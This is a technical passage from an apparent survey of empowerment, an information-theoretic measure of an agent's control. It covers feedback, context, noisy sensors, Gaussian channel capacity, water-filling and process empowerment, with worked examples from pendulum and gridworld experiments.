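The final state is the right output for questions about whether an agent can bring about a result by a deadline. Someone who stores a bit in a memory cares only about what the memory holds at the end. The final state must also be the output when the receiver has no record of the process.

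Trajectory output measures total influence, including effects that don't last. A pianist's choice of notes affects the audience even though the room is silent after the concert. Suppose someone resets the switch to off after the agent's tenth action. Empowerment is then zero if the output is the state after the reset, but still 5.31 bits if the output is the whole trajectory.

The limits on the two values also differ. Final-state empowerment can't exceed $\log_2|\mathcal{S}|$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, so a two-state switch has at most 1 bit. The limit for trajectory output, $n\log_2|\mathcal{A}|$, grows with the horizon $n$. A trajectory value of 5.31 bits is a total over ten steps, so it doesn't mean the agent can choose among $2^{5.31}$, or about 40, final states.

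When the output is the whole trajectory, empowerment also includes control over timing. In one of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' deterministic examples, a person can reach any of four goals at any of three steps and then stays there. Including the case where the person reaches no goal, there are 13 possible trajectories, which give 3.70 bits of empowerment, but only five final states, which would give 2.32 bits. The other 1.38 bits come from the choice of when to arrive. Whether they should count depends on whether anyone cares about the timing.

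Some goals concern the path. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention eating an apple after finishing the coffee, and never entering a certain room. The final state may not show whether a person achieved either goal. For such goals, they describe one remedy, which is to redefine the state so that it records its history. The final state then contains the whole trajectory, so empowerment has the same value whichever of the two is used as the output. The same world can therefore have different final-state empowerment depending on how much of the past its states record. An agent that leaves footprints on the open grid has more possible final states than one that doesn't, even though both can make the same moves.

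The next state is enough when only an action's immediate effect matters, but it misses effects more than one step away. The state at a random discounted time suits an agent with no natural deadline, and Ji and colleagues use it to learn skills whose effects extend many steps ahead. The discount factor then sets the effective horizon. With $\gamma=0.9$, about 65% of the weight falls on the first ten steps, so an agent that needs more than ten steps to have an effect will get a low score even if the effect is permanent.

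## What observation can and cannot recover

In most of the examples so far, an agent with feedback knew where it started and saw every later state without error. Real agents may not know their starting state, and their sensors are imperfect. Both problems limit what an agent gains by observing, and so does when an observation arrives.

### Knowing the start and finding out later

Capdepuy uses "context" to mean information the agent has before its first action, such as a memory or a current sensor reading. Feedback is information that arrives while the agent is acting. Over a single step, context can help the agent, but feedback arrives too late to affect its only action.

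Capdepuy's example is a line of three cells. The agent can move left, stay or move right, and if it tries to move past either end, it stays in place. From the middle it can reach three cells in one step, so its empowerment is 1.58 bits. From either end it can reach two, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be at either end.

| Action | From the left end | From the right end |
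|---|---|---|
| left | left end | middle |
| stay | left end | right end |
| right | middle | right end |

If nobody knows which end the agent is at, each action can lead to two of the three cells with equal probability, so one bit of uncertainty about the outcome remains once the action is known. Without knowing the action, the uncertainty is at most $\log_2 3$ bits, so the capacity is $\log_2 3-1=0.58$ bits. If both the agent and the receiver know the starting end, the capacity is 1 bit.

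In this example, it is enough for either the agent or the receiver to know where the agent starts. If only the receiver knows, the agent can move left or right with equal odds, and the receiver can work out the move by comparing the start with the finish. If only the agent knows, it can choose between going to the middle and staying at its end, and the receiver can tell these apart without knowing at which end the agent started.

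With more moves, the agent can deal with its uncertainty in other ways. The next table gives the empowerment, in bits, when the receiver sees only the final cell.

| Moves | Start unknown, no feedback | Start unknown, feedback | Agent knows the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

With two moves, feedback fully makes up for the missing context. To finish in the middle, an agent can stay where it is for the first move, see which end it is at, and step inwards on the second. Without feedback, "left, left" and "right, right" still always reach the two ends, but no fixed pair of moves reliably reaches the middle.

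With three moves, the agent needs neither context nor feedback. The wall stops an agent that keeps moving left, so, as Capdepuy points out, it is certain to be at the left end after two moves. The sequence "left, left, right" therefore takes it to the middle from either end.

### How much a context can add

An agent has to build its context from its own past actions and sensor readings. Capdepuy tested this on an eight-by-eight grid, with a sensor that detected only whether each side of the agent had a wall. One-step empowerment was 0.25 bits without a context and 0.69 bits when the agent used its last action and current reading as context. The action and reading together had an entropy of 3.86 bits, but a summary that kept about 2 bits was enough to reach 0.69. As the summary kept more information, empowerment rose almost in proportion, and the gain seemed never to exceed the information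 kept. Capdepuy left open whether the same would hold in other worlds.

The thesis proves a limit for one part of the gain. A context $K$ can help the receiver interpret the outcome even if the agent acts exactly as it would have without it. Keep the action probabilities that are best without a context. The gain from telling the receiver $K$ is then

$$I(A;S'\mid K)-I(A;S')=I(A;K\mid S')\le I(S_0;K),$$

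where $S_0$ is the unknown starting state. This passive gain can't exceed the information that the context contains about the start. But the agent can also choose different actions in different contexts, and Capdepuy found no upper bound on the gain from doing so.

An example shows how large that gain can be. Suppose a control panel has 1,024 settings and two keys, and a coin toss has decided which key works. The agent turns one key and picks a setting. The panel shows that setting if the key works and stays blank otherwise. If the agent doesn't know which key works, its chosen setting appears half the time, so its empowerment is 5 bits. If only the receiver learns which key works, even a blank panel reveals which key the agent turned, and empowerment rises to 6 bits. This passive gain of 1 bit is the largest the inequality allows. If the agent learns which key works, it can produce any of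 the 1,024 settings or a blank panel, and its empowerment is just over 10 bits.

One bit of context therefore adds 5 bits of empowerment. The pattern in the grid was specific to that grid, where knowing about a nearby wall changes the result of only a few moves.

### A faulty reading at the switch

Suppose the agent acts twice on the noisy switch and reads it in between, but the reading may be wrong. The output is the switch's true final state.

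After the first action, the switch is in the intended state with probability 0.9. If the reading disagrees, either an accident has happened or the sensor has made a mistake. Write $e$ for the chance of a wrong reading. An accident is the likelier explanation only if

$$0.1\,(1-e)>0.9\,e,$$

which means $e<0.1$. The agent should then trust the reading. It will be wrong about the switch with probability $e$, and after the final accident its result will be wrong with probability $0.1+0.8e$. If the sensor errs between 10% and 90% of the time, the agent does best to ignore it. (A sensor that errs more often than that is useful again, because the agent can assume the opposite of what it reads.)

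| Reading wrong | Information about the switch (bits) | Chance of a wrong result | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0.469 | 0.10 | 0.531 |
| 5% of the time | 0.298 | 0.14 | 0.416 |
| 10% of the time | 0.211 | 0.18 | 0.320 |
| 20% of the time | 0.105 | 0.18 | 0.320 |

A sensor that errs 5% of the time gives less than half the gain in empowerment that a perfect one does. One that errs 20% of the time provides 0.105 bits of information about the switch, but empowerment stays at its open-loop value. When its reading disagrees with what the agent expects, there is only a 31% chance that an accident has happened. An agent that acted on the reading anyway would get the wrong result 26% of the time, and its empowerment would fall to 0.173 bits.

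A reading that is useless on its own can become useful in combination with others. For example, the agent might take a third action and get a second reading, with each reading again wrong 20% of the time. If both readings disagree with what the agent expects, there is a 68% chance that the switch is in the wrong state, so the agent should correct it. After any other pair of readings, it should carry on as planned. This policy raises empowerment from the open-loop value of 0.198 bits to 0.252 bits. A policy that responds only to the latest reading can't exceed 0.198 bits.

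An agent that sees only part of the state, or sees it with errors, therefore needs a memory, unlike one that sees the full state. Its policy has to depend on the history of its actions and readings. The agent can summarise this history as a belief, which is the probability of each state given those actions and readings. For the switch, the belief is a single number, the probability that the switch is on. *Prediction and Empowerment* uses a more general policy, which acts on whatever the agent has retained of its history. An agent with too little memory may have less closed-loop empowerment than its sensors would allow.

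### When noisy feedback cannot help

Faulty readings of the switch help because the effect of a flip depends on the current state. Readings don't increase the capacity of a memoryless channel, such as the lamp whose "on" and "off" buttons each work nine times in ten. The lamp's capacity stays at 0.531 bits per step even with perfect feedback. Noisy feedback can't do better, because an agent with perfect feedback could always add the noise itself.

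Li and Elia (2011) prove in *The Information Flow and Capacity of Channels with Noisy Feedback* that if the noise in the feedback persists over time, a sender that keeps making real use of the feedback can't reach the capacity of even a memoryless channel. The receiver doesn't observe the errors in the feedback, so it can't distinguish the effects of those errors on the sender's inputs from the effects of the message. The sender has to use part of its rate to resolve this ambiguity, and would do better to ignore the feedback.

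The same confusion affects directed information. Suppose an agent always presses the button that matches its last reading of the lamp, and the reading is wrong 20% of the time. The lamp then changes with probability 0.26 at each step, and after the first step the directed information from actions to states is

$$h(0.26)-h(0.1)=0.358\text{ bits per step}.$$

But the agent follows a single fixed rule, so there is no choice of policy for the receiver to learn about. The 0.358 bits come from the sensor's errors, which reach the lamp through the agent's actions. For a sender with a message $W$, Li and Elia correct for this by subtracting the part of the directed information that remains once the message is known:

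$$I(W;S_1,\ldots,S_n)=I(A\to S)-I(A\to S\mid W).$$

When the message is the policy, the left-hand side is the mutual information between the policy and the trajectory. Using the policy as the input therefore gives the right value even when the sensor is faulty, whereas maximising directed information may count sensor errors as influence. With perfect feedback, the policy and the past states determine every action, so the subtracted term is zero.

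### Influence that the sensors miss

If the output is the agent's own sensor reading, as in the 2005 definition, the sensor matters a second time. Capdepuy splits the path from action to reading into a motor channel, from the action to the next state, and a sensor channel, from that state to the reading. The reading depends on the action only through the state, so by the data-processing inequality

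$$C_{\text{sensorimotor}}\le\min(C_{\text{motor}},\,C_{\text{sensor}}).$$

The same argument works with policies as inputs, as long as the final reading depends only on the final state. Feedback can increase the agent's control over the final state, but it can't correct errors in the final reading, which comes after the last action. With a sensor that errs 5% of the time, two-step empowerment at the switch is 0.416 bits if the output is the final state and 0.329 bits if the output is a final reading from the same sensor.

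The actual value may be well below both limits, because the agent may affect one thing and perceive another. Capdepuy gives the example of an agent that can see but can only make sounds. Its actions change the world and its eyes carry plenty of information, yet its empowerment is zero because it never perceives the effects of its actions.

*Prediction and Empowerment* bounds how much influence the sensor can hide. For any choice of policies,

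$$I(\Pi;S_n\mid s_0)-I(\Pi;O_n\mid s_0)\le H(S_n\mid O_n,s_0).$$

A receiver that sees the true state as well as the sensor reading gains at most the information about the state that the reading lacked. A sensor that leaves little uncertainty about the state therefore can't hide much of the agent's influence. On the open grid, the sensor that couldn't detect the box hid up to 1.86 bits of influence.

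An agent's perceived influence can also exceed its actual influence on the outcome of interest if that outcome is only part of the state. For example, an agent that can cover its own camera controls what it observes without affecting the room. A constant error doesn't change how options rank by perceived influence. *Prediction and Empowerment* shows that the possible loss from using this ranking depends on how much the error varies between options. An agent that seeks high perceived empowerment may therefore prefer the places where its readings are easiest to manipulate.

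### What a bit of observation is worth

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd (2000) call feedback control "essentially a zero sum game", in which each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of the system's entropy.

In their model, a system starts in a random state $X$, a controller takes one action $A$, and the system moves to a new state $X'$. An open-loop controller's action is independent of $X$, while a closed-loop controller's action may depend on it, perhaps through a faulty sensor. Control aims to reduce entropy, by the amount $\Delta H=H(X)-H(X')$. The bound is

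$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}}\le\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}+I(X;A).$$

*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2004) proves the bound by considering one action at a time. When the controller takes action $a$, the starting state has the distribution $p(x\mid a)$. An open-loop controller that always took $a$ from that distribution would reduce the entropy by the same amount, so the reduction is at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$. Averaging over actions gives $H(X\mid A)-H(X'\mid A)\le\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$. Since $H(X')\ge H(X'\mid A)$, the inequality still holds with $H(X')$ in place of $H(X'\mid A)$. Adding the mutual information $I(X;A)=H(X)-H(X\mid A)$ to both sides gives the bound $H(X)-H(X')\le\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}+I(X;A)$.

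Their simplest example is a bit that the controller can leave or flip without error. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a controller that can't see it can't reduce its entropy, while one that sees it can reduce the entropy to zero. With a sensor that errs with probability $e$, the controller gathers $1-h(e)$ bits of information and removes exactly that much entropy.

The bound allows one bit of information to improve the result by more than one bit, because $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ is the best open-loop result over *all* starting distributions, not just the one the closed-loop controller faces. Suppose the panel with two keys starts at a random setting, the wrong key leaves it there, and the controller wants it at zero. A controller that knows which key works removes 10 bits of entropy. One that doesn't know removes only 5, since it turns the right key half the time. One bit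 of information has therefore improved the result by 5 bits. The theorem still holds, because an open-loop controller could remove 10 bits if its key were certain to work, so the bound is 10 + 1 = 11 bits.

In other cases, an observation lowers the entropy of the final state by less than the information it provides. At the noisy switch, a perfect reading before the second action provides 0.469 bits but lowers the entropy by only 0.211 bits, from 0.680 to 0.469. Touchette and Lloyd define a controller's efficiency as the ratio of the entropy reduction to the information, which is 45% here.

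The bound is most informative when every action increases the entropy. In a chaotic system, small differences between states grow at each step. If every action multiplies them by at least $2^{\lambda}$ on average, the controller must gather at least $\lambda$ bits of information per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. In a simulation of a chaotic map, Touchette and Lloyd used feedback to hold the state near a chosen point from step 50 to step 150. The instability returned as soon as they switched the feedback off.

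This theorem concerns making one result more certain, whereas empowerment measures how many results an agent could choose between. A machine whose only button resets it to zero may remove a lot of entropy, but it gives its user no empowerment because there is only one thing to do. For the noisy switch, observation raises two-step empowerment by 0.211 bits and lowers the final entropy by the same amount. The two amounts match because the agent can aim for "on" or "off" equally well and the output can always reach its maximum entropy of 1 bit. Without that symmetry, the reduction in entropy need not equal the gain in empowerment.

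## Continuous systems with noise and feedback

When states are continuous, such as a pointer's position along a ruler, the definitions of empowerment stay the same except that integrals replace sums. But empowerment is infinite unless noise limits how finely the receiver can distinguish states.

### Noise sets the resolution

Suppose an agent can place a pointer anywhere on a one-metre ruler and the receiver can read its position exactly. The agent could encode any amount of text in the decimal digits of a single position, so the capacity has no limit. *C-STEP* (Daubt and Redder, 2026) explains this with differential entropy, the continuous counterpart of entropy. In a deterministic system, the next state has a differential entropy of minus infinity once the action is known, so the mutual information is infinite in every state.

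Noise makes the value finite, provided the actions also have a limited size. Suppose the position changes by

$$x' = x + u + w,$$

where $u$ is the action and $w$ is normally distributed process noise with mean zero and variance $N$. The usual limit is on the average of $u^2$, which may not exceed a fixed amount $P$, the power. The 2013 survey by Salge and colleagues concedes that the only reason for this form of limit is that it makes the problem tractable. The capacity is then

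$$C=\tfrac12\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{P}{N}\Big),$$

and the agent achieves it by drawing $u$ from a normal distribution with variance $P$. With $P=4$ and $N=1$, the capacity is 1.16 bits. If the typical size of the noise halves, it rises to 2.04 bits, and if it halves again, to 3.01. Each further halving adds about one more bit.

The amount of noise can also change which of two states scores higher. Suppose an agent with power 4 can move along a single line in state A, where its pushes have three times their usual effect. In state B it can move in two independent directions, with the usual effect in each. With a noise variance of 1, A scores 2.60 bits and B scores 1.58. With a variance of 0.01, A scores 5.91 bits and B scores 7.65. As noise decreases, the number of independent directions matters more relative to the size of the effect in each.

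Adding noise only to keep the capacity finite is therefore a substantive choice. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* adds noise to represent a realistic sensor, and *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* adds a small amount to the final state to keep the capacity finite. The result describes the agent if its sensor really has that much noise. Otherwise, the noise level is a free parameter that researchers should report along with the horizon.

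Daubt and Redder remove the noise from the definition. They observe that when the noise is small and the same everywhere, maximising capacity amounts to maximising the differential entropy of the next state. They therefore define empowerment as the logarithm of the volume of states the agent can reach without a collision. This value still depends on the choice of units, since measuring in centimetres instead of metres adds a constant to every score. In their experiments, they multiply a navigation reward by $\log(c\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the reachable volume and $c$ is a "safety coefficient". Changing $c$ has the same effect as changing the assumed resolution.

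The choice affected how a simulated drone behaved. Over 100 maps, a drone trained on the navigation reward alone succeeded 82% of the time. Adding the empowerment term raised the success rate to 89% at $c=10$, 92% at $c=1$ and 99% at $c=0.5$. The drone trained at $c=0.5$ took 7.63 seconds to clear the obstacle, compared with 6.56 seconds for the drone trained without empowerment.

### Dividing power by water-filling

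Most continuous systems are nonlinear and have several dimensions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2012), in *Approximation of empowerment in the continuous domain*, made the calculation fast by treating the world as a set of parallel Gaussian channels. The method follows the path that the system would take from $s_0$ without control or noise. For small actions and disturbances, the final state differs from the end of that path, $\bar x_n$, by an approximately linear amount:

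$$y \approx \bar x_n + F\mathbf u + H\mathbf w + v.$$

Here $\mathbf u$ contains all the actions, $\mathbf w$ all the process noise, and $v$ is the error in the final reading. The matrices $F$ and $H$ contain the derivatives of the final state with respect to each action and each disturbance. All the noise goes into one covariance matrix,

$$\Sigma = H\Sigma_w H^{\top}+\Sigma_v,$$

in which an early disturbance counts for more or less depending on whether the dynamics have amplified or damped it by the last step. If the actions have covariance $K$, the mutual information is

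$$I=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{|F K F^{\top}+\Sigma|}{|\Sigma|},$$

where the bars denote determinants. The open-loop capacity is the maximum over all $K$ within the power limit.

To find it, rescale the outcomes so that the noise has variance 1 in every direction. A singular value decomposition then splits the system into independent channels with gains $g_i$, and the problem becomes how to divide the power among them:

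$$C=\max_{\sum p_i\le P}\ \tfrac12\sum_i\log_2(1+g_i^2p_i),\qquad p_i=\max\!\Big(\mu-\frac1{g_i^2},\,0\Big).$$

The solution is called water-filling because it divides power among channels the way water settles in a vessel with an uneven floor. The floor has height $1/g_i^2$ in section $i$, and the amount of water equals the total power. The water settles at the level $\mu$, and its depth in each section is that channel's share. With floors at heights 1 and 4, a power of 2 all goes to the better channel, so directions that an agent with little power could influence only faintly add nothing to its empowerment. A power of 5 raises the level to 5, which gives the channels 4 and 1 and a capacity of 1.32 bits.

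The gain is squared because power scales with the square of the signal's amplitude. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) omits the square on the singular value, so implementing the formula as printed gives a different answer.

*Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby, 2017) derives the control capacity of linear systems in continuous time, with both process and sensor noise. In the paper's example, the capacity levels off as the horizon lengthens, because the effects of early actions die out. The same happens in the discrete system $x'=0.5x+u$. An action's effect halves at each step, so its contribution to the variance falls to a quarter. However many steps the agent has, the combined squared gain stays below $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\cdots=\tfrac43$.

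### Correcting and signalling with the same power

When an agent in a continuous system has limited power, any power it uses for feedback to correct a disturbance is unavailable for its message. This tradeoff did not arise with the noisy switch, where one flip corrected an accident and flipping used up no limited resource.

Take $x'=x+u+w$ for two steps from a known start, with power 4 at each step and a noise variance of 1. The receiver sees only the final state,

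$$x_2=x_0+u_1+u_2+w_1+w_2.$$

An agent that fixes both actions in advance does best by making them equal. Their sum is then twice either action and has variance 16, while the noise has variance 2. The capacity is $\tfrac12\log_2(1+16/2)=1.58$ bits.

An agent that sees $x_1$ can work out $w_1$, since it knows its own first action. Suppose its second action cancels a fraction $k$ of that disturbance. The correction uses power $k^2$ and leaves $4-k^2$ for the message, while the noise in the final state falls to $1+(1-k)^2$. The capacity with this rule is

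$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{\big(2+\sqrt{4-k^2}\big)^2}{1+(1-k)^2}\right).$$

| Fraction of $w_1$ cancelled | Power spent on correction | Variance of the message | Variance of the noise | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16.00 | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 15.50 | 1.25 | 1.87 |
| 0.87 | 0.76 | 14.45 | 1.02 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 13.93 | 1.00 | 1.95 |

A small correction takes very little power, because the power needed grows with the square of $k$, the fraction of the disturbance corrected, while the noise falls in proportion to $k$. As $k$ approaches 1, further correction removes almost no noise but still uses power, so the agent should leave some of the disturbance in place. An agent with less power should leave more. With power 1 per step, the best $k$ is 0.56, and feedback raises the capacity from 0.79 to 0.96 bits.

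The best linear rule, which makes the correction proportional to the disturbance, achieves 1.96 bits. A nonlinear policy might do better. Even if the receiver knew $w_1$, so that only $w_2$ obscured the message, the capacity would be at most $\tfrac12\log_2 17=2.04$ bits. Closed-loop empowerment therefore lies between 1.96 and 2.04 bits.

When the receiver sees every state, it can subtract the first disturbance itself. Each step then carries 1.16 bits, for a total of 2.32, and feedback does not increase that total. Chen and Gunduz (2025), in *Implicit Communication in Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control Systems*, prove a general version of this for a controller that must keep a linear system steady while sending a message through the system's movements. The best input is the ordinary optimal control plus an independent normally distributed signal. Because the receiver sees the same states as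 the controller, it can work out the control part and subtract it.

Sending a message then makes the system less steady. In the example, suppose the controller's only goal is to keep the average squared distance from zero low. It can get this down to 1 by cancelling the whole state at each step, but then it sends no information, like the agent that keeps the switch on. If it allows an average of $1+V$, Chen and Gunduz's formula gives $\tfrac12\log_2(1+V)$ bits per step. Allowing an average of 5 instead of 1 therefore lets it send 1.16 bits per step.

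This separation of control from communication fails when the controller and receiver have different, noisy observations, and for that case Chen and Gunduz give only a lower bound. Rips and Sabag (2025), in *Communication over LQG Control Systems*, study the case in which both see the same noisy measurements. They derive an upper bound, computable by convex optimisation, on the directed information from inputs to measurements under a limit on the control cost. They prove that the bound is exact for systems with one-dimensional states, and it appeared exact in all their tests on larger systems.

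An agent may also be able to cancel disturbances from other agents. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* adds the effects of other agents' actions to the noise covariance and recalculates each agent's water-filling until no agent can increase its empowerment alone. The action sequences are fixed in advance, so an agent's empowerment does not reflect its ability to observe a disturbance from a neighbour and compensate for it.

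### Why unstable states can score highly

In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024) used the open-loop Gaussian method to control pendulums without a task reward. At each moment, the controller chose the action that led to the state with the highest empowerment. Their simplest pendulum had a 1 kg mass on a one-metre rod, and the controller's torque could not exceed 1 newton metre, about a tenth of what it would take to hold the pendulum out horizontally. With a horizon of only half a second, the controller swung the pendulum back and forth for about 13 seconds, brought it upright and kept it there. The same method balanced a pole on a cart and a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint.

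Their explanation is that empowerment measures how sensitive the future is to control. Near the upright position, a small push grows into a large difference, whereas at the bottom gravity pulls the pendulum back. They connect this to Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast small differences grow in a dynamical system. By varying when the agent acts and when the receiver measures the outcome, they define a family of measures that includes ordinary empowerment and a version of Lyapunov exponents limited to directions the agent can control. The pendulum swung upright under all three measures they tested.

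But instability also amplifies process noise. We can compare $x'=x+u+w$ with $x'=2x+u+w$, in which every displacement doubles at each step, as when a pole starts to fall. In this comparison, the agent has a total power of 4 over two steps, only the final state counts, and whichever noise is present has variance 1.

| Noise and feedback | Displacements persist (bits) | Displacements double (bits) |
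|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise only, actions fixed in advance | 1.58 | 2.20 |
| Process noise only, actions fixed in advance | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Process noise only, best linear correction | 1.45 | 1.57 |

Instability helps against sensor noise because it amplifies the message before that noise is added. But it amplifies process noise as much as the message, so the advantage disappears when the noise is in the process. The same is true in more dimensions if the noise enters the system in the same way as the control, as the random torque does in Tiomkin and colleagues' pendulum. If that torque were the only noise, then as far as the linear approximation holds, every state where the agent could influence both angle and speed would have the same open-loop score, and the controller would gain nothing by swinging the pendulum up.

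The preference for the upright position therefore depends on observation noise, which Tiomkin and colleagues describe as setting the method's resolution of the final state. Their capacity formula uses only the gains from actions to states, which is enough when the noise is the same in every direction, but not when process noise matters. Feedback restores the unstable system's advantage, because the agent can correct a disturbance before the dynamics fully amplify it.

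### Linearising around a plan

The calculation describes small deviations from the path the system would take if the agent did nothing. A pendulum at rest at the bottom would stay there, so the calculation describes small movements around that point. It can miss a wall that the system would reach only after a strong push, or a grip the agent could get by first moving its hand.

In October 2026, *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* proposed linearising around a planned sequence of actions instead. The random actions now have a mean $\bar{\mathbf u}$ that need not be zero:

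$$\mathcal E(x_0,\bar{\mathbf u})=\max_K\ \tfrac12\ln\big|F(x_0,\bar{\mathbf u})\,K\,F(x_0,\bar{\mathbf u})^{\top}+\Sigma_\epsilon\big|.$$

A fixed mean carries no information, but it moves the system to places where $F$ may be larger. The controller tries many plans, favours those with high scores, carries out the first action and then plans again. The formula leaves out the entropy of the added noise, $\tfrac12\ln|\Sigma_\epsilon|$, which must be subtracted to make the score a capacity. The omission doesn't affect the ranking of plans.

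With this method, a simulated one-legged hopper recovered from a fall and settled in a crouch, which scored higher than standing straight. The earlier method, which used a passive path, failed to stabilise the hopper. In further tests, three pendulum systems started hanging down and received a task reward only when almost exactly upright. The table gives the share of time each system spent upright after an initial swing-up period, averaged over ten runs with the cross-entropy method, one of the four planning algorithms.

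| System | Task reward only | Empowerment only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 0% | 59% | 100% |
| Pole on a cart | 0% | 76% | 99% |
| Double pendulum | 0% | 3% | 46% |

Empowerment clearly helped the planner find the reward, but two of the other planners never got the double pendulum upright even with both terms. Results also depended heavily on the horizon, and a longer horizon was not always better.

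The new formulation still measures open-loop empowerment. The controller reacts to what happens by replanning after every step, but the score for each plan assumes that the agent will not react. The score also covers only the neighbourhood of one plan. For an agent that could go to either of two distant rooms, it would cover one route and omit the choice between the rooms.

In *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, Shah and Tiomkin (2026) avoid having to choose a noise level by using Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, the rate at which a dynamical system produces new, distinguishable trajectories. They distinguish the rate under a fixed control sequence from the rate under a policy that responds to the state. In the system $x'=2x+u$, small differences in state double at each step under any fixed sequence, so the rate is 1 bit per step. Under the policy $u=-1.5x$,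 these differences shrink and the rate is zero. The rate under a policy measures how much instability the policy fails to suppress, not how many outcomes the agent can choose among.

### Process empowerment

Process empowerment, which Tiomkin and colleagues introduced in 2025 for discrete worlds, lets the agent react within the score itself. Its input includes the intermediate states as well as the actions, so the quantity to maximise is an average over whole histories:

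$$\mathcal E^{\mathrm{PR}}_n(s_0)=\max_{\text{policies}}\ \mathbb E\left[\log_2\frac{p(s_n\mid s_0,\ldots,s_{n-1},a_1,\ldots,a_n)}{p(s_n\mid s_0)}\right].$$

Feedback enters through the average, since the policy determines which histories occur. Process noise enters through the fraction. The open-loop formula has $p(s_n\mid s_0,a_1,\ldots,a_n)$ on top, so noise from every step lowers the value. Process empowerment puts the intermediate states on top as well, and these already contain the effects of all noise before the last step. In a Markov world that the agent sees fully, the formula reduces to

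$$\mathcal E^{\mathrm{PR}}_n(s_0)=\max_{\text{policies}}\big[H(S_n\mid s_0)-H(S_n\mid S_{n-1},A_n)\big].$$

Only the noise of the last step counts against the agent. Earlier noise adds to the variety of final states and raises the score.

To compute the maximum, Tiomkin and colleagues extend the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm:

1. Start with random action probabilities for every possible history.
2. Compute how probable each history of actions and states is, given each final state.
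3. Update the action probabilities after each partial history. An action gains probability if it leads to futures with high process empowerment, or if the final state will make it easy to identify the history so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities settle.

A program can update the steps of the horizon in parallel, but the number of histories still grows exponentially. Tiomkin and colleagues state that the solution is unique, but only its value can be unique, because an agent with two identical actions can split the probability between them in any way.

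In a Markov world, process empowerment can never be below the capacity from policies to the final state, because the policy affects $S_n$ only through $S_{n-1}$ and $A_n$. It is therefore an upper bound on closed-loop empowerment, just as the open-loop value is a lower bound. The Gaussian example shows that the bound can reward the wrong behaviour. With power 4 per step, process empowerment over two steps is

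$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\big(1+(\sqrt5+2)^2\big)=2.12\text{ bits},$$

which is above the ceiling of 2.04 for any real choice of policy. To reach it, the agent has to push in whichever direction $x$ has already moved, which adds 0.89 of the first disturbance to the final state where a good sender would cancel 0.87 of it. Someone who sees only the final state would then learn 1.02 bits about the agent's initial choice, less than the 1.58 bits available without feedback.

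As in the earlier three-state example, chance alone can produce positive process empowerment. If $x'=x+w$, process empowerment over $n$ steps is $\tfrac12\log_2 n$, which is 0.5 bits for two steps and 1.66 bits for ten. An agent seeking high process empowerment could therefore prefer drifting at random for ten steps to operating a reliable switch, which provides 1 bit.

### The bridge, the hallway and the race

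Tiomkin and colleagues compared process and open-loop empowerment in three simulated worlds. In "Windy Bridge", a three-step bridge with deadly water on both sides connects a narrow area on the left with a large open one on the right. The agent can move in four directions, but with probability $\alpha$ the wind moves it to a random neighbouring cell instead. At $\alpha=0.3$, open-loop empowerment fell towards the middle of the bridge and rose again beyond it, so an agent that only moved to increase it would stay on the left. Process empowerment rose steadily across the bridge and averaged 2.49 nats, or about 3.6 bits, over all states. The two measures were equal without wind, and the gap widened as the wind grew stronger.

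The wider gap is weak evidence of robustness. Process empowerment is at least as large as open-loop empowerment by definition, and part of the difference comes from the wind. If $\alpha$ were 1, the agent's actions would have no effect, but on open ground process empowerment would still be 1 bit over two moves. Tiomkin and colleagues also report scores for states but don't report how often an agent following those scores crossed the bridge. On a bridge one cell wide, wind of this strength would blow the agent into the water on 15% of its steps. Whatever the agent observed, at least 39% of attempts to cross three such cells would fail, because it can't correct a fatal step.

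The other two worlds test behaviour. The agent has a position and a velocity, and its actions change only the velocity. A ready-made plan, which the paper calls an oracle, supplies an action for every state. When noise doesn't intervene, the agent follows the empowerment score with probability $\zeta$ and the plan otherwise.

In "Hallway", the plan is to move right, but it doesn't account for a horseshoe-shaped obstacle in the middle. Without noise, an agent following only the plan got stuck when it started in the middle of three rows. Adding either form of empowerment, with a horizon of 3, steered it around the obstacle. When noise moved the agent to a random neighbouring cell at least 20% of the time, open-loop empowerment no longer helped, but process empowerment still did.

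"Race" uses a circular track with deadly cells and edges. The plan drives the agent around the track but pushes it off at a few places. Without noise, both measures helped the agent stay on the track. With 25% noise, process empowerment still kept it on, but open-loop empowerment failed almost completely.

Tiomkin and colleagues call this use of the measure "empowerment cushioning". A designer solves the simple, deterministic version of a problem and adds empowerment to keep the agent in places where it can still manoeuvre when conditions are less favourable. The two experiments support the idea as a proof of concept, but they show example paths without success rates or numbers of trials, so they don't establish how reliable the cushioning is. The agent's model also includes the probability of noise and the places where the plan goes wrong, so the disturbances are less surprising to the agent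 than they sound.

The experiments also do not show that feedback caused the improvement. Both agents observed their state before every real action, but their scores differed in two ways. Process empowerment allowed imagined actions to respond to noise, and it counted earlier noise as influence. In worlds with deadly cells, the second difference could help by itself. A dead agent has only one possible future, so a score that rewards varied futures will steer the agent away from death even if much of the variety comes from chance. Separating the two effects would require running the same tasks using as the score the capacity from policies to the final state, which allows feedback but gives no credit for noise.

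## Estimating closed-loop empowerment from experience

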